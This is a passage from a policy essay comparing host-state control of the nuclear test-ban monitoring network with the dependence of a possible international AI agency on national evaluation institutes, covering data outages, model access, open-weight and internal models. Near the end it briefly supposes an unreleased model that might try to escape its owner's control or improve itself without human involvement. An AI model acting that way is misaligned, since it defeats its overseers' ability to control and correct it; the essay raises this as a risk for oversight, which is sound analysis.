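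The published coordinates make a firm answer difficult. The CTBTO placed the events near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E, about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. SWP nevertheless places the source beneath the test site and describes "two clearly distinguishable explosions". It also suggests that the second signal came from the collapse of the cavity that held the first explosion. That would mean there was only one explosion, and the collapse should have happened in the same place.

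That does not refute SWP's explanation, because the coordinates may be badly off. NORSAR said that nobody could determine the location precisely with one high-quality station. PS23, the array at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, is about 780 kilometres from Lop Nur. At that distance, a five-degree error in the wave's measured direction moves its apparent source by nearly 70 kilometres, more than the gap between the two points. The same uncertainty would hamper an on-site inspection if the treaty were in force, because the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that area is about 36 kilometres across, too small to include both points.

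Kitov, who helped write the CTBTO staff's manual chapter on the network, reanalysed the data using a more sensitive method, waveform cross-correlation. Ordinary software detects a sudden rise in ground motion above the background. Cross-correlation compares the recording of a known event with each stretch of new data to find one with the same shape. Waves from two events close together travel along nearly the same path, so their recordings look alike even if one event is much weaker. Under ideal conditions, the method can find a signal with a tenth of the amplitude of the surrounding noise.

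Kitov used 76 known events as templates to search three days of data, from 21 to 23 June 2020, for events in a large area around Lop Nur. The search produced 30 events, 12 on each of the first two days and 6 on the third. The secretariat's official bulletin listed only one event in that area over the same three days, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for a potential test.

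The 30 events are not evidence that China tested a weapon. Twenty of them fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial activity. Software found all 30, and no analyst has checked them. Kitov had only a date from news reports, not a time, and the paper does not link any of the events to 9:18 UTC.

The choice of templates also limited the search. They came from the secretariat's bulletins, and Kitov's catalogue for the region begins in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so the templates were very unlikely to include a Chinese nuclear explosion. They were also spread over a coarse grid, but at regional distances the method works best when the template is within a few kilometres of the new event. Existing recordings of China's 1990s tests, including some from Makanchi, would be better templates for a search aimed at the test site, although even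 a good match would show only that something similar happened nearby.

Kitov's clearest finding is that the bulletin seems reasonably complete for the region only above about magnitude 4, so many real events below that level are missing from it. The absence of the 9:18 events is therefore very weak evidence that they weren't real.

Evidence from outside the network is no more decisive. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched public earthquake databases and found nothing at the site that day. But two images of one area cannot exclude a test elsewhere on a very large site, and an event of magnitude 2.75 could easily be too small for those databases. Nobody has announced detecting radioactive particles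 or gas, which Osugi notes would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion, but a well-contained test need not release any, as North Korea's in 2009 showed.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The evidence does not justify either government's certainty. An explosion and a small earthquake are both plausible, and the seismic data do not make a nuclear test more likely than other kinds of explosion.

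### Whether Chinese stations could have helped

It is not public whether China's stations were sending data on 22 June 2020. They probably were, since the CTBTO said in April 2020 that their data had flowed almost without a break since the contract talks ended. But it said this two months before the events, and neither of Floyd's statements mentions a Chinese station.

Only two of the certified Chinese stations were seismic, the arrays at Lanzhou and Hailar. Lanzhou is about 1,400 kilometres from the reported coordinates and Hailar about 2,500, both much further than Makanchi. Lanzhou might have recorded a faint signal, and because it lies on the opposite side of Lop Nur from Makanchi, even that could have improved the location estimate considerably. NORSAR had only one high-quality station, which could mean that Lanzhou's signal was too weak or that its data were missing.

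The most useful recording would probably have come from Urumqi. In 2012 its data were available from an American archive after about a month, under a cooperative programme with the US Geological Survey. A clear downward first motion there would end the dispute by proving that the event was an earthquake, but an upward one would not settle it, because earthquakes produce those too. The first motion might also be too weak to read at magnitude 2.75, since the 20 events in the earlier study were all of magnitude 3.4 or more.

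China presumably has better evidence than anyone else. Its national earthquake catalogues for 1973 to 1989 were already nearly complete down to magnitude 2.5, and its instruments have surely improved since. If the events were earthquakes, nearby Chinese recordings could probably show it, and publishing them would be a far more effective reply than a denial. SWP similarly complains that Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation. But Beijing's silence is only weak evidence of guilt, because a government may not want to reveal how well it monitors the area around a military site, whatever happened there.

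### Who can do without the host's data

Governments with strong national technical means lose the least when a station is missing. The US system, run by an Air Force centre, has satellites that detect the flash, radiation and electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, none of which the CTBTO's network measures. It can also concentrate on countries that worry the US government, while the treaty's designers spread their stations evenly over the globe. The National Research Council judged the US system superior to the CTBTO's network, and the United States is still trying to improve it. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports an underground chemical explosion on 30 September 2026 that officials said would help the United States detect low-yield nuclear tests.

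The National Academies recalled in 2002 that the nuclear-weapon states had monitored one another's compliance with earlier test limits using only their own instruments, and that other countries had appeared satisfied with that. On this view, a host's control over its stations is tolerable because neighbouring countries will record any large explosion, thousands of earthquake stations outside the network add to the coverage, and the major powers can detect most of the remaining explosions themselves.

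This argument is convincing for explosions above about 500 tonnes. It is much weaker for smaller ones, where the Council says identification may depend on one or two of the closest stations. Governments are now arguing about these smaller tests. According to Liang's summary of the Council's findings, even tests below 100 tonnes could help a country check a weapon's safety or develop simple low-yield devices.

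National technical means also help mainly the countries that own them. Few governments have anything comparable to the American system, though some others have strong seismology, including Norway through NORSAR and Britain through its Atomic Weapons Establishment, whose scientists regularly publish studies of doubtful events. Without the network's data, most of the treaty's signatories would have to rely on what another government told them.

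A government's word about its secret evidence can be hard to check. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Yeaw declined to say whether Washington had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Officials who can see the secret evidence may also disagree about it. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) describes an apparent dispute among American intelligence agencies in 2001 over whether preparations at Lop Nur were for low-yield nuclear tests or subcritical experiments. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction.

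SWP considers the evidence about June 2020 inconclusive but advises the German government to take the accusation seriously. It says more information from the United States would allow a better assessment. Germany can examine the recording from Kazakhstan for itself, but not any other evidence the United States may have.

A missing station can hurt even the best-equipped government, because secret evidence is of limited use in public. The Council recommended in 2012 that the United States support the network whether or not the treaty took effect, partly because its data give governments a common basis for discussing a suspected violation. When American officials set out their case against China in 2026, the recording they released came from PS23, which belongs to Kazakhstan.

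## How much bargaining power hosting gives a government

A government has leverage over an organization when it can get something by credibly threatening to withhold something else. A host state's main threat is to withhold data. The threat is strong if the CTBTO would lose a lot and could not get the data elsewhere, and credible if the host would lose little by carrying it out.

A host government's bargaining power can depend mainly on whether another country could replace it. The CTBTO had planned to hold its next large inspection exercise in Sri Lanka, but in February 2025 Sri Lanka announced that it could no longer host it. By May, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025), the commission had approved negotiations with Namibia, where the exercise took place in November 2026. Sri Lanka's withdrawal delayed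 the exercise by about a year, so a threat to withdraw would have given it little bargaining power. A monitoring station is harder to replace because the treaty fixes its location, although stations in neighbouring countries can usually still record a large explosion.

Hosting a station gives a government bargaining power only if the government also wants something the secretariat can give. The secretariat can offer equipment, training, maintenance money and some flexibility over contracts. It cannot lift sanctions or change American nuclear policy, and in late 2025 the commission froze its budget in nominal terms for the next two years. A host can therefore win only fairly small concessions from the secretariat. A major power that wanted more would have to use its stations to pressure other governments, and the most powerful of those have their own ways of detecting tests.

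### Hosts that cannot keep a station running

A host gains no leverage from a data outage if it lacks the means to restore the data, as is the case for many gaps at auxiliary seismic stations. The host pays for these stations' upkeep, which CTBTO calls a "significant challenge" for developing countries whose stations are not part of a larger network with its own maintenance programme. CTBTO pays for transmission, so a poor host can have a working transmitter but no money to repair the seismometer.

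In 2024 the auxiliary network delivered 84 percent of its data. That is the same as if about 16 of the 110 certified stations had sent nothing all year and the rest had met the 98 percent requirement. Money explains only part of the shortfall, because the primary seismic stations, whose upkeep the CTBTO funds, delivered 88 percent, down from about 96 percent ten years earlier. Delivery from radionuclide stations rose, reaching 95.5 percent for particles.

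The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for auxiliary stations in poorer countries. In 2025 the secretariat bought new equipment for stations in Bangladesh, Djibouti, Morocco, Peru and the Philippines. A host that let its station decay until a donor paid for the repair would get only the working station it was supposed to have already, along with the running costs.

### Where a host can apply pressure

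| Point of pressure | What the host could hold back | Public evidence of use as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Operating contract | Data, until the terms suit it | China in 2018 and 2019, though the motive is inferred |
| Customs | Release of equipment and spare parts | None; slow clearance invites suspicion at most |
| Visas and site access | Entry for engineers and inspectors | None |
| Replacement of old equipment | Consent and practical help | None |
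| Timing of agreements and building work | A signature or a finished station | Long delays, but no known demand |

The operating contract is the most obvious place for a host to bargain because it has to set payment and duties. By mid-2025 the CTBTO had operating contracts or similar arrangements for 170 certified stations and noble gas systems, and 141 stations used its standardized plans for operation and maintenance. The plans are meant to control costs, but they also make it harder for one host to demand much more than the others get. A stoppage may also hurt the institute that runs the station, which depends on the contract for payment, even if the government loses nothing.

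A government can hold up a station's spare parts at customs without meaning to, because an official's request for another form can delay them as long as a minister seeking a concession could. The CTBTO calls swift clearance essential and presses hosts for tax-free imports, but it does not publicly accuse any of them of obstruction. Facility agreements help by putting the tax exemption in writing. Indonesia's came into force in 2025, while the secretariat was still trying to get the country's remaining auxiliary stations working again.

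It is even harder to judge how much bargaining power a host gets from controlling visas and access. Russia's facility agreement gives it 45 days to object to visiting staff, which would be enough to postpone an awkward visit. There is no publicly known case of Russia or any other host using such a power to obtain something.

Each replacement of old equipment gives the host another chance to bargain, because it can involve an import, a visit and a new review of the station's certification. The secretariat worked on 62 such projects in 2025, including China's seismic arrays at Hailar and Lanzhou and three Russian stations. Two of the Russian stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were the first to come back after the outages of August 2019. But the host also depends on the secretariat for replacements, because the secretariat pays for most of the equipment. If a government refused them, its station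 would eventually stop working. That could suit a government that wanted to leave the network quietly, but it is a poor way to win better terms.

Host states' delays in building stations are well documented, but there is little evidence that they used those delays to bargain. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, promised in 2013 to complete all of his country's monitoring facilities within two years. CTBTO (2014) reports that he repeated the promise in November 2014, when about 25 of its 32 facilities were certified. Russia finished in December 2023, seven years after the second deadline. There is no public sign that it asked for anything in return, and low priority would explain the delay as well as bargaining would.

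### What the secretariat says about a silent station

Documented cases are scarce, perhaps partly because the secretariat says so little. During the 2019 outages it did little more than pass on the operators' explanation, and China's year-long gap became a public controversy only after the data had been back for months.

Governments are much better informed than the public. About 2,000 authorized users in 153 states can obtain the network's data, so they can see when a station has stopped sending data. Lassina Zerbo wrote in August 2019 that "all data are available to our Member States" (The Moscow Times). But 34 signatories had no access in 2025, so they depend on what others tell them, as journalists do.

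The secretariat has good reasons to be careful. It will need the same operator's help again, and the hosts that have signed the treaty sit on the commission that directs its policy. Its executive secretary, Robert Floyd, also needs the support of member states, which extended his term by four years in November 2024. Calling a host a liar would also be unlikely to get the data any sooner.

The remaining tools are praise and persuasion. During his visit to China in January 2018, Zerbo admired the "rapid pace" of certification, although the country's first station had taken twenty years. CTBTO's *Remarkable progress* records that he also told senior military officers that more certifications would confirm China as a "centre of excellence" and open the way for it to host training and workshops. The offer was sensible, given that he had little else to give, but all five certified stations still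 stopped sending data later that year.

Zerbo was bolder in public about Russia than his polite language suggests. He thanked Lavrov in 2014 for his "consistent support" and the Russian operators in 2019 for theirs, but his plume simulation let readers draw the obvious conclusion without his accusing anybody.

Floyd has been more openly critical, though of a host's decisions about the treaty rather than how it runs its stations. Floyd (2023), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, called the Russian parliament's vote to revoke ratification "very disappointing and deeply regrettable". The statement also recorded Russia's assurance that it would keep operating every station on its territory and share the data with all states. Recording this was useful because any later interruption would break a recent Russian promise.

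Floyd's tone then softened. In April 2024 he was "pleased" that Russia had reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty, TASS reported. In Moscow in March 2026, he told Lavrov that Russia's continued support was "greatly appreciated". Lavrov praised him for keeping the organization's work "depoliticized" (Yeni Şafak's *Russia warns nuclear non-proliferation regime at risk of collapse* (2026)). The praise may have been ordinary courtesy, but it also showed Floyd that Russia likes dealing with a secretariat it considers depoliticized.

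Floyd has not had to deal publicly with anything like the outages of August 2019, so it would be unfair to conclude that he is more timid than Zerbo was about stations that stop sending data.

### What holds hosts back

A host that stops sending data draws attention to whatever it might want to hide. The silence of five Russian stations did at least as much as the explosion at Nyonoksa to make observers ask what Russia was concealing. Melissa Hanham, an arms control analyst quoted by Finnegan, said that Russia was setting "a terrible precedent". A host with nothing to hide would therefore risk a lot of suspicion for little gain if it withheld data in a dispute over a maintenance contract.

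Loss of standing seems to be a weaker restraint. In May 2026, two and a half years after Russia revoked its ratification, Latvia's foreign minister was still raising the matter with Floyd, according to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Criticism from Latvia is unlikely to trouble Russia much. Criticism would probably matter more from the many countries outside the Western alliances that have ratified the treaty and whose support Russia and China want.

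Hosts also use the network to watch other countries and to defend their own conduct. When Donald Trump accused Russia of secret testing in 2025, Lavrov replied that Washington could check through the global seismic monitoring system (The Moscow Times, 2025). In February 2026, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, likewise answered the American accusation by citing Floyd's statement that the network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that China did not comment on the two small seismic events the network had recorded.

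A government that relies on the network's data to defend itself against accusations of testing has a reason to keep its own stations running, because its defence would be less convincing if it had just disconnected them. Wanting other countries' data is a weaker reason. Access comes with signing the treaty, so a host that switched off its stations would not automatically lose it, but other hosts might then switch off their stations too.

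### Russia since 2023

Russia chose not to use its monitoring stations as leverage in 2023, although it had a good opportunity to do so. Its relations with the West were very poor, it was already revoking its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it hosted the second-largest share of the network.

On 10 October, before parliament voted, Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia would continue to "share its data and receive others' data". He presented the revocation as a way of matching the United States, which had signed the treaty without ratifying it and still had access to everything the network recorded (TASS's *Moratorium on nuclear tests remains*). ICAN, a campaign against nuclear weapons, explains that the new law removed the article on ratification from Russia's law of 2000 but preserved cooperation with the monitoring system.

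Vladimir Putin signed the law on 2 November. On 23 December the last Russian station, a seismic one at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk in the far east, passed certification. TASS's *Russia to boost its contribution into nuclear test monitoring* (2024) quotes Viktor Korshak, who runs the Defence Ministry's monitoring service, as saying that Russia had met all its obligations and that the United States had not yet finished its own stations. By the CTBTO's count, only one station worldwide was certified between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and it was an auxiliary seismic station, so it must have been the one at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk.

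Korshak had an interest in making Russia look good, but Floyd confirmed the main point. In November 2024 he said that 32 Russian stations were supplying data (Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit* (2024)). In 2025 the CTBTO held a training course for Russian station operators in Dubna, where the radionuclide station had stopped sending data in 2019. In November 2026 a Russian journalist asked Floyd whether Russian experts were taking part in the exercise in Namibia, and he replied "Yes, of course!" (Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026)).

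Russia has made its moratorium on nuclear testing conditional on American behavior. Ryabkov told Floyd in April 2024 that whether Russia kept to it depended "entirely on what the United States does". He apparently didn't set the same condition for hosting the monitoring stations. Either Moscow thinks threatening the stations would gain it little, or it values the network too much to risk it.

Even so, the events of 2019 are no less worrying, because a government can cooperate for years and still cut off the data for two weeks when it has something to hide. That would be concealment rather than leverage, since the host wouldn't be asking for a concession. The total of 32 stations supplying data also doesn't measure how reliably each one does so.

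### The United States as host and operator

In theory, the United States has the strongest bargaining position of any host. It has more monitoring facilities than any other country, it could do without the network more easily than anyone else, and it paid 22 percent of the CTBTO's budget in 2016. It has also never ratified the treaty. Yet no American government is known to have threatened to withhold its stations' data.

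American pressure has come through money instead, and some of it looks accidental. In 2007 the United States lost its vote in the commission because it had not paid its dues of about $23 million (Washington Times 2007). The State Department had asked Congress for only $14 million, citing general budget cuts, and then missed a deadline for requesting more. The United States does not seem to have withheld the money to get anything from the commission. The lost vote also shows that the commission can penalize a member while the treaty is not in force, though it is not known to have done so over missing data.

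Representative Joe Wilson and Senator Tom Cotton later deliberately tried to stop American funding for the commission. Each introduced a bill, and the House of Representatives adopted Wilson's as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2018. But even these opponents of the treaty wanted to protect the stations, and both bills made an exception for the monitoring system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the stations are of little use without the data centre that analyses their recordings.

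The United States has also paid for stations elsewhere. It pledged up to $25.5 million to rebuild HA04, a hydroacoustic station in France's southern territories. CTBTO's *Large voluntary contribution by the United States* describes the pledge as the largest contribution of its kind the organization had received.

The United States probably has little to gain from threatening to disrupt the network, because it wants the data that other hosts supply. It would also be disrupting the work of its own institutions, since American technicians run many of the stations. But its relationship with Floyd's organization is very unequal. Floyd said in April 2026 that he had raised nuclear testing with Lavrov in Moscow but had been unable to get a meeting with Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state (Rudaw). The United States has so much money and equipment in the network that it may not need to make threats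 to have its wishes taken into account.

### Whether host ownership was worth it

The best argument for host ownership is that the countries that matter most might not have accepted stations without it. The Russian Defence Ministry and the Chinese military were very unlikely to accept a network of foreign-owned sensors in the 1990s. Even if they had, a station owned by the test-ban organization in Vienna would have been an easy target in 2023, when Russian politicians were looking for ways to show their displeasure. Because Russia owned its stations, Korshak could instead boast about them as a national achievement.

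Ownership also brings in people who know the local conditions. Floyd credited the University of Alaska team that built IS54 with "deep technical knowledge and years of Antarctic field experience" (University of Alaska Fairbanks). The CTBTO could hardly keep a comparable team for every climate. A national institute that uses the recordings for its own research or earthquake warnings has a further reason to keep the instruments working.

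Even if host ownership was necessary in Russia and China, it may not have been necessary everywhere. Some governments already accept a good deal of foreign involvement. Several auxiliary stations, for example, operate in collaboration with the US Geological Survey.

Ownership of a station is also separate from control over its data. A government could own the building and the seismometer while the recordings went directly to Vienna, and it could agree in advance to a penalty for cutting the link. The need to respect sovereignty explains why Russia owns the station at Dubna, but it does not by itself explain why Dubna's data have to pass through a Russian data centre, or why there is no set penalty if the station stops sending data without explanation. Russia might have refused to host stations on stricter terms, since it negotiated many of the existing terms in its own favour. But that dispute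 would have been about control, which the CTBTO was not obliged to concede just because it had conceded ownership.

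## Whether the comparison holds for AI evaluation

The most advanced AI models belong to private companies, mainly American and Chinese. How much of the stations' history applies to an international AI agency depends on what national evaluation institutes can learn about those models and who can obstruct their work.

### What a model evaluation is

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The testers start with a possible danger, such as the model helping a criminal break into a company's network. They write tasks that resemble it, for example finding and exploiting a flaw in a copy of real software, and give the model tools and a limit on time or money. They run each task several times, score the attempts and decide what the scores imply for the world outside the test.

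Some evaluations measure a model's ability, and others measure its safeguards, which are the training and filters a developer uses to try to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. If testers have only the public version of a model and it declines to write a working attack, they cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards are working. Privileged access lets them find out while the developer still has time to fix any problem.

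AI safety methods are still new. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Who tests unreleased models, and on what footing

The AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 and is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. The institute is not asking for more power, and its own plan for the field, *Towards technical best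 practice for frontier AI development* (2026), disclaims any attempt to "mandate requirements" for developers.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Fortune, 2026), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It, too, tests models by agreement with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports new testing partnerships with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updates to those Anthropic and OpenAI entered in 2024.

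On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order that provided for another voluntary framework. Under it, a company may give the US government a powerful new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that the order expressly disclaims compulsory licensing.

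The companies seem to have less choice than the order suggests. Later in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by July the White House was choosing which companies got new models, while still calling participation voluntary.

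The European Union has a firmer legal basis, because Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. But the act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful that the Commission could use it to examine a model that a Californian laboratory keeps for its own use.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten countries besides Britain. Several of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The network compares methods and runs joint tests, but membership does not give an institute the right to another's models or results. For their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose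 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so they did not need privileged access.

### The argument that an AI agency would be more exposed

Several proposals for an international AI agency would leave much of the work to national bodies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's own regulation met agreed standards, and its members would restrict AI-related trade with countries that failed. Such an organization would get most of its information about models from the regulators it was judging. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes several possible bodies. One would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, while another would give safety researchers computing power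 and access to advanced models.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has a less formal plan. He wants the G20 governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, partly so that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also opens the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The offer does not mention passing on models or test results, which an international agency would need most.

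*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends that governments build an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will. The test-ban network began in much the same way. A group of scientific experts started meeting in Geneva in 1976, twenty years before the treaty, and its trial exchanges of seismic data grew into the present system. The network of AI institutes looks more like that group than like the secretariat in Vienna, because its specialists are working out common methods before any government is obliged to share data.

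If governments did set up an agency on top of these institutes, the argument that it would be in a weaker position than the CTBTO goes like this:

1. The agency would depend on the evaluation institutes of a few governments.
2. Those governments could delay, withhold or stop results, as hosts of monitoring stations have done with data.
3. An explosion sends signals across borders, whereas a model inside a company's data centre need not.
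4. The agency would therefore be more exposed to its hosts than the CTBTO is.

### Whether the agency could go round the institutes

Organizations outside government can also evaluate AI models, so the agency might not need government institutes. It could hire independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, a British firm, or sign agreements with developers directly. Independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which is free to anyone. The physical obstacles are also small. The CTBTO needs Russia's consent to have a monitoring station in Siberia, but an evaluator in Geneva can test a model in California over the internet.

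Events in September 2026 weigh strongly against this argument. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had apparently already complied by withholding its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The institute had the staff, the software and a working relationship with both companies. An international agency with its own contracts would have met the same obstacle.

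A contract requiring the company to provide access might have helped a little by giving it a reason to refuse a request, but not an order like the one the US government had issued in June under its export-control powers.

Independent evaluators may also become less independent. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, predicts that these evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. It adds that some are already moving closer to national-security bodies to develop their methods alongside the government institutes.

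The agency would therefore depend on the few governments with authority over the developers, above all the United States and China, and these may not be the ones with the best institutes. Britain has perhaps the strongest institute in the world, yet in September it was in much the same position as the secretariat in Vienna when a station stops sending data. An agency that relied on Britain would be one step further away, because Washington, the company and then London could each stop information from reaching it.

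### Whether anyone would notice a missing result

The American request did not last long. A senior official said it was meant to secure US systems before the models were shared with partners, and told Politico that Washington was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

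Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report and the Telegraph's. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

Seventeen days is far shorter than the year or more in which China's certified stations sent nothing, but it can still matter because a pre-release test has a deadline. A seismic recording that reaches Vienna late still shows what happened, whereas a test that starts after a dangerous model has gone on sale is too late to prevent its release. The 30 days of early access in the American order could also make a foreign tester too late if the company planned to release the model soon afterwards.

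It's also unclear how secure the restored access is. The White House finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unknown whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

The points above concern access to models, but a government could also withhold an evaluation that its institute had finished. The main objection is that these institutes publish often. The British one has released a comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills and a large study of how AI persuades people, among much else. An institute with that record would have to explain why it had suddenly stopped publishing, and researchers who want credit for their work are unlikely to help suppress it.

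This restraint is real but weaker than the one on station hosts. When a primary seismic station stops sending data, anyone with access to its data can see the gap within minutes. An institute chooses what to test, when to finish and whether to publish. Unless it has to announce its tests in advance, outsiders cannot know that a result is overdue. According to Wired's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology completed a study of weaknesses in several AI systems shortly before Trump's second term and never published it. The public learned of this months later, from journalists. The CTBTO's own records would have shown a station outage of that length from the first day.

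### What an outsider can learn about three kinds of model

Seismic waves leave a test site whether or not the government there consents, but what leaves a data centre depends on how the company distributes its model.

| Model | What an outsider can test | What stays hidden | Who can cut the outsider off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | The complete model, with or without its safeguards | How the company trained it, and what else the company has | Nobody, once copies have spread |
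| Closed, on public sale | The public version, through the company's service | Ability behind the safeguards, and the model's inner workings | The company or its government |
| Unreleased, used inside a laboratory | Nothing | Almost everything, perhaps including the model's existence | Nobody needs to |

The weights of a model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a company publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards with further training and study its internal calculations. Testers in different countries can each compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that they all have the same model. The argument fails in this case because the agency would be better off than the CTBTO. It could study an exact copy of the model for as long as it needed, which seismologists cannot do with an explosion.

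The British institute has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models. On hacking tasks they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Because the weights are public, the Chinese government could not have withheld that result. For now, outsiders can examine some of the best Chinese models more thoroughly than the best American ones, which is roughly the opposite of what the history of the monitoring stations would suggest. The American review before release will also exempt open models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The drawback is that testers get an open model only when everybody else does, and nobody can recall it if they find something alarming. The developers could also stop publishing their weights.

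Outsiders can test a closed model that is sold to the public by asking it questions. A success proves that the model has an ability, but a failure or refusal proves much less, so public testing gives a lower limit on what the model can do. This limit is still useful because most criminals face the same safeguards as the testers. However, the company can change the model without changing its name, and it can close testers' accounts if they ask too many questions about subjects such as nerve agents.

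The US government can cut off everyone's access to an AI model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company as saying it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted them less than three weeks after imposing them. Close allies, which had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical computer systems, also lost access, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

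Public access is therefore a good answer to the claim that models send no signals, but only while the developer's government allows it, whereas no government can stop seismic waves from crossing its borders. An agency's testers might well have been among the foreigners the June order shut out. The order also did Washington some harm. Brookings, the American research institute, argues that it strengthened other countries' wish to stop depending on American AI, which may make a repeat less likely.

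Outsiders can test almost nothing about an unreleased model that a laboratory uses for its own work. They might notice purchases of chips, a new power line or a burst of published discoveries. An employee might talk, and intelligence agencies may learn more than they admit. Security incidents could also provide some evidence, since Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report them. Outsiders could infer from these clues that a powerful model exists, but not whether it could design a pathogen or would try to escape its owner's control.

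The secrecy is usually temporary, because companies want to sell what they build, and an internal model may be on sale within a few months. By then the laboratory may have used it to build the next one. The British institute wrote in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and Burnham's warning in November concerned systems that improve themselves with little or no human involvement. This would happen inside a laboratory, so the British government is most worried about models at the stage when outsiders know least about them.

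### Whether it would be more exposed than the CTBTO

An AI agency could be more robust than the monitoring network because several institutes could test identical copies of a model. A model behaves the same way in Tokyo as in London, whereas a station's value depends on its location. If one institute refused to run a test or reported an implausible result, another could run the test within days, so no single institute would have much bargaining power. Each would be as replaceable as Sri Lanka was when it pulled out of the inspection exercise and Namibia took over.

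This works only if each institute has a copy. Institutes can hold their own copies of an open-weight model, but a closed model normally runs on servers that the developer controls. Ten institutes testing it over separate connections could all lose access at once, just as one broken link could have cut off several Russian stations. The monitoring network is less fragile because its hosts decide separately whether to share data. China had no say in whether Kazakhstan shared its recording of the 2020 tremors. No other country is similarly placed to observe an unreleased American model.

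The CTBTO also depends on host states more than the argument assumes, since it may need the suspected government's own stations to identify very small explosions. An unreleased model is comparable to one of those explosions, except that it produces no equivalent of the weak seismic signal that even a small explosion sends into neighbouring countries.

There is one reason to expect AI developers to be more cooperative than the host states. The hosts that stopped sending data in 2018 and 2019 were governments, and at least one of them probably had a military secret to keep. AI developers are companies that want customers and a reputation for safety, and most of the leading ones gave the British institute access without being legally required to. They may resist their own government's attempts to keep testers out. Anthropic said publicly in September that it was working with the US government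 to widen access to Mythos 5.1 "as quickly as possible", although it did not defy the request.

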